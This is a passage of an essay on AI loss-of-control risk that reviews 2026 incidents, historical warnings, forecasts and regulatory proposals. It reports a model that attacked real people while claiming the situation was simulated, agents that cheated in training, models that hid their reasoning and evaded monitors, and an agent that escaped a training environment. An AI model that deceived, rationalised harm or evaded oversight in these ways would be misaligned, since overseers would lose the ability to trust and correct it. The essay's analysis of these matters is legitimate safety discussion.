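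Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the test, which might also seem to excuse it, since attacking a character in a game is not wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to examine this. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

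*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) also reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the situation was simulated, this information should have reduced the attacks. The model may have distrusted the information, since test designers do invent characters, but that explanation fits poorly with its own statements that an attack would do real harm. It seems more likely that the talk of simulation was at least partly an excuse, and that it influenced the model's actions less than someone reading its reasoning would think.

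The replays did not show what was driving it instead. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the original behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

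### Visible reasoning is becoming less dependable

Investigators of both incidents relied heavily on what the models wrote while working. The OpenAI agents wrote bluntly about cheating, and a monitor that had read their reasoning could have raised the alarm. Mythos 5, however, wrote a justification that did not hold up. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder by convincing a monitor that an attack is only an exercise. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real fault even when the model says it is in a simulation.

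In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called visible reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for overseeing AI. They urged developers to consider how their decisions in building a model might make its reasoning harder to monitor.

Some of that damage now seems to be under way. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

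Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. They are also better at keeping specific things out of their reasoning when told to. When researchers instructed models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The reasoning is therefore becoming more valuable to monitors even as it becomes less complete.

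*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网科技, reports that models still find it hard to keep something out of their reasoning over very long stretches of text, and that AISI gave no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A model that can hide its reasoning on request may not do so unasked, but overseers who rely on visible reasoning have to assume that it could.

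Part of the change may come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Improvements at this stage that make a model more capable may also make it better at reasoning without writing the steps down. If so, developers can't preserve visible reasoning just by taking care in the later stages of training. AISI says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

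## Dated warnings that the moment to act is now

After the incidents of July 2026, several prominent researchers warned that people must act on AI now or lose the chance. Others have given such warnings since 1960, some naming a date or a condition, so claims like premise 4 have a track record.

For this argument, a moment is a turning point if something is about to change that would be hard to reverse, there is at least a rough time limit, and people can do something useful before the limit that would work less well afterwards. A surgeon who warns that a tumour will soon spread is describing a turning point, but an astronomer who warns that the sun will one day burn up the Earth is not, because nobody can do anything useful about it yet.

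### Wiener and Good

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace ("pari passu") as the machines' performance. This is an early version of premise 3. Wiener's main reason was speed. A machine may finish a task before anyone understands how it is doing it, so criticism comes too late to matter. He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because it makes six months of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it.

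Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026 until it learned what its agents were doing.

Wiener gave no date for any disaster. The article's only dated forecast came from friends who expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and Wiener declined to endorse it because he was no chess expert. They were right, as Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, reached master level in 1983. Wiener's own warning set a condition instead of a date, and people are not meeting it in their understanding of how models work internally. They cannot yet fully explain even the small adding network, while the leading models have become far more capable.

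I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked as a wartime codebreaker, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

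In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good expected such a machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", as today's leading systems do. He also thought its designers would need to understand more about the brain or human thought. Developers have since built very capable systems mostly by training them, with much less of that understanding than he expected.

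Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also wrote that people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Companies that now plan to use AI systems for alignment research are relying on much the same condition.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes that condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He notes the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, so he gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Neither period has ended, so both forecasts could still be right.

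### The pause letter and Ian Hogarth's essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described a race to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. Yoshua Bengio signed it (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*), and by 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.

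No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July. The six months passed without a disaster, and within about a year several companies had models at least as good as GPT-4.

The letter's signatories did not predict a disaster by any date, though critics can easily count it as a false alarm. They asked for time for laboratories to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would check. The letter therefore met two of the conditions for a turning point, a time limit and something to do. Its case for the third, irreversibility, was much weaker, because it did not show that training a model slightly better than GPT-4 would be hard to undo. The models that caused trouble in 2026 came several generations later.

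A few weeks after the letter, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published an essay in the *Financial Times*. Longreads quotes his warning that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth wanted companies to slow down, cooperate, spend more on alignment and accept some government oversight.

He borrowed an example from a 2021 lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic without harming fish or leaving toxic by-products. The AI obeys, but it sets off a reaction that uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. Wiener had made the same point in 1960 with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

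Hogarth gave no date either, but his essay may have had more practical effect than the letter. In June 2023 the British government appointed him to lead a taskforce on advanced AI, which became AISI. The institute has since found faults in leading models and measured how hard they are becoming to monitor, but the race Hogarth wanted to slow has continued.

### Bengio and Irving in 2026

In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, a TIME essay dated 9 September 2026, Bengio described the recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The following week he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" and that AI needed guardrails like those for nuclear weapons (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). He said that society "needs time" to put institutions and treaties in place, but gave no deadline. He called the destruction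 of humanity an extreme possibility, and added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

Bengio also became more hopeful about the technical problem over the same year. In January, Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported that Bengio's research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". In his October appeal to researchers at AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, and that groups like his non-profit, LawZero, lacked time and people. He can consistently think that the problem is more solvable than he once believed and that there is less time to solve it.

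In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, put the chance that AI smarter than humans kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He thought that what people do over the next two to ten years, a period ending between 2028 and 2036, would decide the outcome. He did not claim the figure was precise, but used it to convey that researchers still disagree about the most basic questions. He expects them to go on disagreeing until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. An earlier profile, TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, reports that he considers alignment solvable but progress on it slow.

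According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks a superintelligent system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train for.

The July incidents included a crude version of each skill, from the break-in at Hugging Face to the fake identities that Claude Mythos 5 used on a software maintainer. But the maintainer refused, and Hugging Face shut the attackers out. These episodes are very far from showing a system that could overcome everyone who tried to stop it. They make Irving's list more credible but provide little evidence for or against his 50 per cent figure.

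Only a few months have passed, so it is too early to judge either warning. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI companies to talks on pacing their work. Donald Trump had just dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". In early December, the companies were still releasing new models.

Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, has made the prediction that is easiest to check. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jurkovic thinks there is roughly an even chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 without a substantial slowdown. Jurkovic also gives a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027.

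Surviving such a forecast is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally. The alarmed one gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster by the end of 2027 and 50 per cent by the end of 2030, while the sceptic gives 0.1 per cent for both. If no disaster has happened by the end of 2027, the probability that the alarmed forecaster is right falls from 50 to 47 per cent. If none has happened by the end of 2030, it is still 33 per cent. And if the disaster does happen, there may be nobody left to check the forecast. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability, like Good's, are much easier to check.

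### Russell's earlier transition

Russell has described a deadline that people could miss without noticing. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes him from a podcast. Russell uses "loss-of-control transition" for the change after which people no longer have a say in what happens. An earlier transition comes when the time left before that change is shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of control. The latest safe starting date is then:

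latest start = date of losing control − years of research needed

If people would lose control of AI in 2034 and the research needed to keep control takes ten years, it had to start by 2024. A team that starts in 2027 would finish in 2037, three years late. To catch up, people would have to either delay the loss of control by three years or do ten years of research in seven. Pausing AI development for six months while the research continues would recover half a year.

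In this example, AI systems behave the same way the day after the 2024 deadline as the day before, which is why Russell calls this transition much harder to perceive. People who miss the deadline can still recover by slowing AI down or speeding up the research, but the later transition is permanent.

Both numbers in the subtraction are guesses. If people would lose control in 2029 and need 20 years of research, the deadline passed in 2009, but if they would lose it in 2050 and need five years, the deadline is 2045. The formula also treats control as a problem with a definite solution. On the weak reading of premise 3, partial understanding gives partial control, so several imperfect safeguards might be enough and the research could take less time. Some of the research may also have to wait until the systems it concerns exist.

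Russell says that most of the people he talks to think the earlier transition has passed, but this is an informal poll of one expert's acquaintances. He also reports that people in AI companies tell him they are "not really even working on" the control problem, which is hard to reconcile with the teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that study and audit their models. He explains, more convincingly, that each company fears a competitor will overtake it if it moves people from building the next model to controlling it.

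### Inflection points on a curve

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve's bend changes direction. A logistic curve has one. It describes, for example, bacteria in a dish, which multiply quickly at first and then level off as their food runs out. With a growth rate of 1 and a ceiling of 1, its equation is

*L*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*))

Early on, the logistic curve grows about 2.7 times higher in each unit of time, as the pure exponential *e*^*t* does. The logistic curve's slope is *L*(1 − *L*), which is greatest at the inflection point, where *t* = 0 and *L* = ½. The curve gets steeper until then and flatter afterwards. An inflection point on a logistic curve therefore marks where growth starts to slow, which is almost the opposite of what Suleyman meant in 2024.

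The slowdown is hard to see coming:

| Time before the inflection point | Logistic curve | Pure exponential | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.135 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.368 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50.0% |

Three units before the inflection point, the logistic curve is only about 5 per cent below the exponential, and few measures of AI progress are precise enough to detect that gap. A forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. Fitting an exponential to the logistic curve at 6 and 3 units before the inflection point gives a growth rate of 0.985, so close to 1 that nothing would look wrong. But 3 units after the inflection point, that exponential would be 18 times the logistic curve's value.

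Even a forecaster who is sure that AI progress must soon level off can't tell from the data when it will. Progress also doesn't have to follow a logistic curve. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the growth rate could rise for a time.

The pseudonymous essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress looks exponential only because investment has grown so fast. If so, progress will slow when investment stops growing, whatever the technical limits are. The essay names only two causes of progress, investment and the long-run improvement of computer chips. It omits better training methods, which let developers get more from the same chips and could sustain progress for a while after spending levels off.

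wolajacy uses this to argue against a pause. A pause would end the investment boom, restarting it would be difficult, and never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, so now may be the best chance people will ever have to build it. Like Good's argument, this has the same form as Irving's and reaches the opposite conclusion. "Act now" can mean hurry or stop. The weak point is the claim that a pause would be hard to reverse, because funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s and recovered both times.

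### The Collingridge dilemma

If the deadline is real but nobody knows when it is, people have to choose between acting early with too little knowledge and acting late with too little power. David Collingridge described this choice in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

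The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a version of the same problem. Rules written for chatbots in the spring of 2023 might well have addressed the wrong risks, since few people then would have thought to regulate 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse if they proved wrong. With cars, acting late was difficult but still possible, and governments required seat belts and cleaner exhausts decades after cars became common. A sufficiently capable AI system might prevent people from correcting it, in which case acting late would not work. The dilemma therefore favours early action on AI more strongly the more likely such a system is, and the two sides disagree about that likelihood.

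Irving adds that waiting may not supply the missing knowledge. Today's evidence comes from systems whose work people can still mostly check, and he expects a sharp change once AI systems surpass their supervisors. If he is right, experiments on current models will be least informative about those later systems, where people most need the information. But waiting has had some use, since researchers learned a good deal about groups of agents from the incidents of July 2026, which Hugging Face and OpenAI survived.

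### Why forecasts differ by decades

AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Forecasters disagree about how soon this will lead to AI that surpasses people in general. The AI Futures Project moved its dates much closer in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil defended more distant dates in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) for its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

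| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
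| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts use different milestones. AI could replace AI researchers years before it outperformed good professionals in every desk job, since the second milestone requires it to master even the hardest occupation. The panel also answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress. Such forecasts can change quickly. Before the AI Futures Project's update, even the author with the earliest dates gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

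The rest comes largely from disagreement about how much AI can speed up its own improvement. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work of AI research in almost no time, and people do the other 20 per cent at their old pace. Research then goes five times as fast. At 95 per cent it goes 20 times as fast. But if half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments to run, even perfect AI researchers can only double the pace. Forecasters who agree on what AI does today can therefore disagree widely about next year. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Erdil has long argued that research also needs data and computing power, which smarter software does not automatically provide.

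Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly even when a technology works. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. This is a good reason to expect slow change in most jobs, but it is less reassuring about control, because an AI system can do damage before customers use it. For example, an unreleased model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

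Russell's subtraction turns these dates into deadlines for starting the research. If the research takes ten years and people would lose control in the year AI reached the milestone, the latest start was 2017 on the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI researchers. It is 2030 on Erdil's median and between 2037 and 2040 on the panel's. The second assumption is severe, since AI could pass any of these milestones and stay under control. But people can act before deciding which forecaster is right. A 20 per cent chance before 2029, from someone who expects full automation much later, is enough to justify modest precautions now. Whether it justifies a long pause depends on what people would give up by pausing and how much safer it would make them.

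### False alarms and commercial interests

Every missed date makes the next warning easier to dismiss. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI tallies failed predictions of superintelligence and includes Good's on its page *I. J. Good*. Bengio has called the present a "turning point" more than once, including in comments reported in TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*, and listeners may reasonably question the label when he repeats it.

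Headlines make the problem worse by placing the loss of control earlier than the experts in the articles do. According to the title of Gardels's article, AI has entered the loss-of-control transition, but in the words Gardels quotes, Russell describes it as still to come. Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* (2025) is an interview with the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, who says that AI "hasn't yet outrun our ability to control it", though it is heading that way. By the cliff, he meant that people are no longer alone in producing knowledge.

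People who raise alarms can reply that a warning may be worth giving even if it is probably wrong. A household keeps its smoke detector after several false alarms because missing a fire would be far worse. This is a fair defence of warnings in general, but it would excuse any number of them, and a household learns to ignore a detector that goes off every morning. Warnings can avoid some of this loss of trust by stating what will happen, by when, and what people should do about it. Jurkovic's warning states most of this, but the phrase "turning point" on its own doesn't include any of these details.

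Some critics suspect that the alarm serves the companies. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and large companies can afford strict rules better than small competitors can. Bengio partly supports these critics. He writes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches much like his own when the UN Security Council met to discuss the incidents, but that the heads of the big laboratories do not act like leaders who believe they have a choice. Russell is more sympathetic and thinks the laboratory heads are frightened and trapped, since Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they would stop only if everyone else did.

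Many of the people who have raised the alarm had no AI company to promote. Wiener was a professor who wrote decades before such companies existed, and Bengio's appeal to researchers to leave the companies would damage them if it worked. Bengio does have an interest of his own, because LawZero needs staff and has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Hogarth was asking for a slowdown in an industry he had invested in. Such interests are a reason to check warnings against other evidence, and much of the evidence from July 2026 came from Hugging Face, AISI and outside investigators. Whether the companies gain from the alarm also depends on how governments respond. Expensive licences might protect the largest companies from competition, while limits on the largest training runs would hurt those companies most.

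## Proposals and laws that would act before understanding arrives

Any limit on AI has to specify what people must know about a system before a company may build or release it, and who decides whether they know it. Applying premise 3 strictly would mean banning every system whose mechanism nobody can explain, including all the leading models. Almost nobody proposes this. Suleyman, who made the claim in 2024, has since called for less demanding measures.

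### Suleyman's proposals since 2025

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed a "humanist" superintelligence with little autonomy that would mostly work in one field at a time, such as medicine or energy. He expected narrower systems to be easier to align and contain. He wrote that people would have to contain and align an unlimited superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", because it would keep improving, and that nobody he had met had "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee its safety.

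Limits on autonomy are a form of containment, so they don't require understanding how a system works. Breadth is harder to limit. Suleyman's main example of a narrow system is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of very difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20 per cent. But MAI-DxO is a layer of software that directs general-purpose language models, and it got its best results with OpenAI's o3. It is narrow because of how Microsoft uses the model, which would still be general-purpose without that layer. Suleyman also promised a much broader product, an AI companion to help everyone learn, work and feel supported.

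In the same essay, he wrote that AI had "crossed an inflection point", 19 months after telling the TED audience that humanity was at one. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he said the industry had hit an inflection point. He still thought people could act, so evidently neither of the first two inflection points had made the future hard to change.

In September, Suleyman wanted the leading companies to coordinate, which he said "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Such disclosure would share knowledge of the models' behaviour, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to stop. Suleyman saw obstacles even to placing outside evaluators inside companies, because somebody would have to find a neutral third party, define the evaluators' work, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft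 would join any safety pact. Microsoft published its own code of conduct for developing models that day, with a chain of command and a set of constraints.

By the end of November he had moved from his 2024 condition of understanding to a stricter one, alignment. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he told Axios, adding that in that case "we should stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). A company might meet the new condition without knowing how its system works, if good behaviour were strong enough evidence of good aims.

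The rule has a timing problem, though, because a developer cannot test the aims of a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to judge a planned model by how well its own methods had worked on earlier models, or train the model first and then decide whether to keep it. The second option is close to what companies already do, and it would not prevent a model from causing harm during training or testing.

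Microsoft is building frontier models itself. In the 2025 essay, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he leads, and reported that a new cluster of advanced chips was running. He rejected talk of a race, but wrote that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and that companies and governments would have to solve this together. The essay includes no test that outsiders could use to tell whether Microsoft had failed to align a model and should stop.

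### Waiting for a scientific consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Well over 100,000 people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

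Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no time limit. It also doesn't cover existing AI, so companies could go on selling chatbots and building medical systems. It requires scientists to agree that control is possible, but doesn't specify how much understanding they would want before agreeing.

Nobody has the job of declaring that a consensus exists. Geoffrey Irving thinks there is about an even chance that superintelligence kills everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards to handle most of the risk. If every serious researcher had a veto, the ban could last forever. A government could pick a panel instead, but its choice of members would largely determine the answer.

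The ban needs a limit that inspectors can check before training, because nobody can measure a model's intelligence until it exists. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, proposed one in a draft treaty in November 2025. Countries would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. At realistic efficiency, 16 of those chips would take about five years to perform that many operations, so a developer who stayed under the registration limit would struggle to exceed the training limit.

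This would be easier to enforce than it sounds, because one company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The bigger difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better methods have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model trained at the treaty's limit would match one that had needed 27 times that limit at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, but inspectors would find that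 research much harder to detect than a data centre.

Delay would also postpone AI's benefits, including cures for disease. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from its first day. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million preventable deaths, equal to about 0.4 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points. Irving would think a well-used year could easily achieve that, whereas someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand would think it impossible.

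Another objection to a ban is that rivals would ignore it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A treaty binding the United States and China would address this objection if each could inspect the other. So far they have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no inspections.

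Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and the signatories therefore agree that evidence should decide whether companies build it, but disagree about what to do while nobody understands the systems well enough to provide that evidence. The signatories would wait until scientists had shown that control is possible, while Amodei would continue, more slowly, unless someone showed that it is impossible.

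### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI has since withheld a model because of how it behaved. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

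OpenAI withheld the model without needing to know why it deceived people. Merck did much the same with Vioxx, but only after the drug had reached customers. OpenAI's decision presumably cost it money, which is some evidence that a company will keep a rule that hurts it.

It is weaker evidence about the safety of the models OpenAI does release, because OpenAI chose the standards, ran the tests and judged the results. The November release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not show whether OpenAI had removed the cause of the deception or only the kinds of deception its tests detect. A rule about releases also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable internal models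 that September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed a rule that would apply before release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

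Agreeing on limits requires a way to measure capability. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended measuring it by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text before its developers train it to be useful (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

Suppose a model reads a short text and gives the four words that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The error on each word is −ln *p*, as in ordinary training, and the four errors average 1.15. Perplexity turns the average back into a number of choices:

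perplexity = *e*^(average of −ln *p*) = *e*^1.15 ≈ 3.2

The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1.

OpenAI measures this on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an average error of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Over a passage of 100 word fragments, that drop makes the correct text about ten billion times as probable.

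A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computation because it still applies when a company finds a more efficient way to train. The model's perplexity falls even though the company uses no more computation. In a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and set limits on.

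People can measure a model's perplexity without understanding its mechanism. Pachocki describes training a predictor as a simpler and "less interpretable" process than designing software. Under the plan, as Kaplan summarises it, companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This turns premise 3 into a working rule, but requires knowledge of behaviour rather than mechanism. The rule might take effect fairly soon, because AISI found in December that models are becoming harder to monitor.

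The plan does not identify the point at which AI would become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a halt to AI development for years, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI can measure perplexity to two decimal places without knowing at what value its safeguards would fail. Altman and Brockman do not propose a value for the first limit, name anyone to check that companies keep to the limits, or suggest a penalty for companies that don't. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't suggest how it would decide.

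### What perplexity leaves out

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on perplexity.

He mainly objects that it measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, and it can become much more capable while the score stays the same. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems before answering. GPT-4o and o1 both have an average error of about 0.904, but GPT-4o is rated 127 and o1 142.5 on a capability index Kaplan used.

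According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A 2023 agreement not to exceed GPT-4's score would have blocked few of OpenAI's releases before GPT-5.3, although the models improved enormously in that time. Changes in how OpenAI divides text into fragments might explain some of the apparent plateau, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

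Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on a capability index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore about 52 per cent as fast, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent, so under a limit a year's progress would take about two years. That delay could be worthwhile, but the estimate comes from a period when no company faced a limit. Ivanov is not sure that it applies to the leading companies, especially if they put all their effort into the later stages of training.

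Kaplan expects them to do that, and warns that it "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get them by cheating, as OpenAI's models did in training before the July attack. A limit on perplexity could shift more effort into reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that can never write the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z. More subtly, a company could alter a model so that it always gave half its probability to a junk symbol that never appears in real text. This would halve the probability of every correct fragment, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the average error. A model with an error of 0.76 would then score 1.45, much worse than GPT-3.5, but filtering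 out the junk symbol would restore all its ability.

An outsider with access to the model would notice that trick at once. But each company currently tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.76 with a figure from Anthropic. A shared, independently run test on secret text would address both problems, but not Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's reply includes evaluators working inside the companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks.

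### Amodei's case for a regulator

In June, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States should regulate leading AI models roughly as its Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Companies would have to submit their models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high standards.

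He had previously asked for much less because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the serious risks would take, a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices and tests. Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities persuaded him that the risks had arrived and that disclosure was no longer enough.

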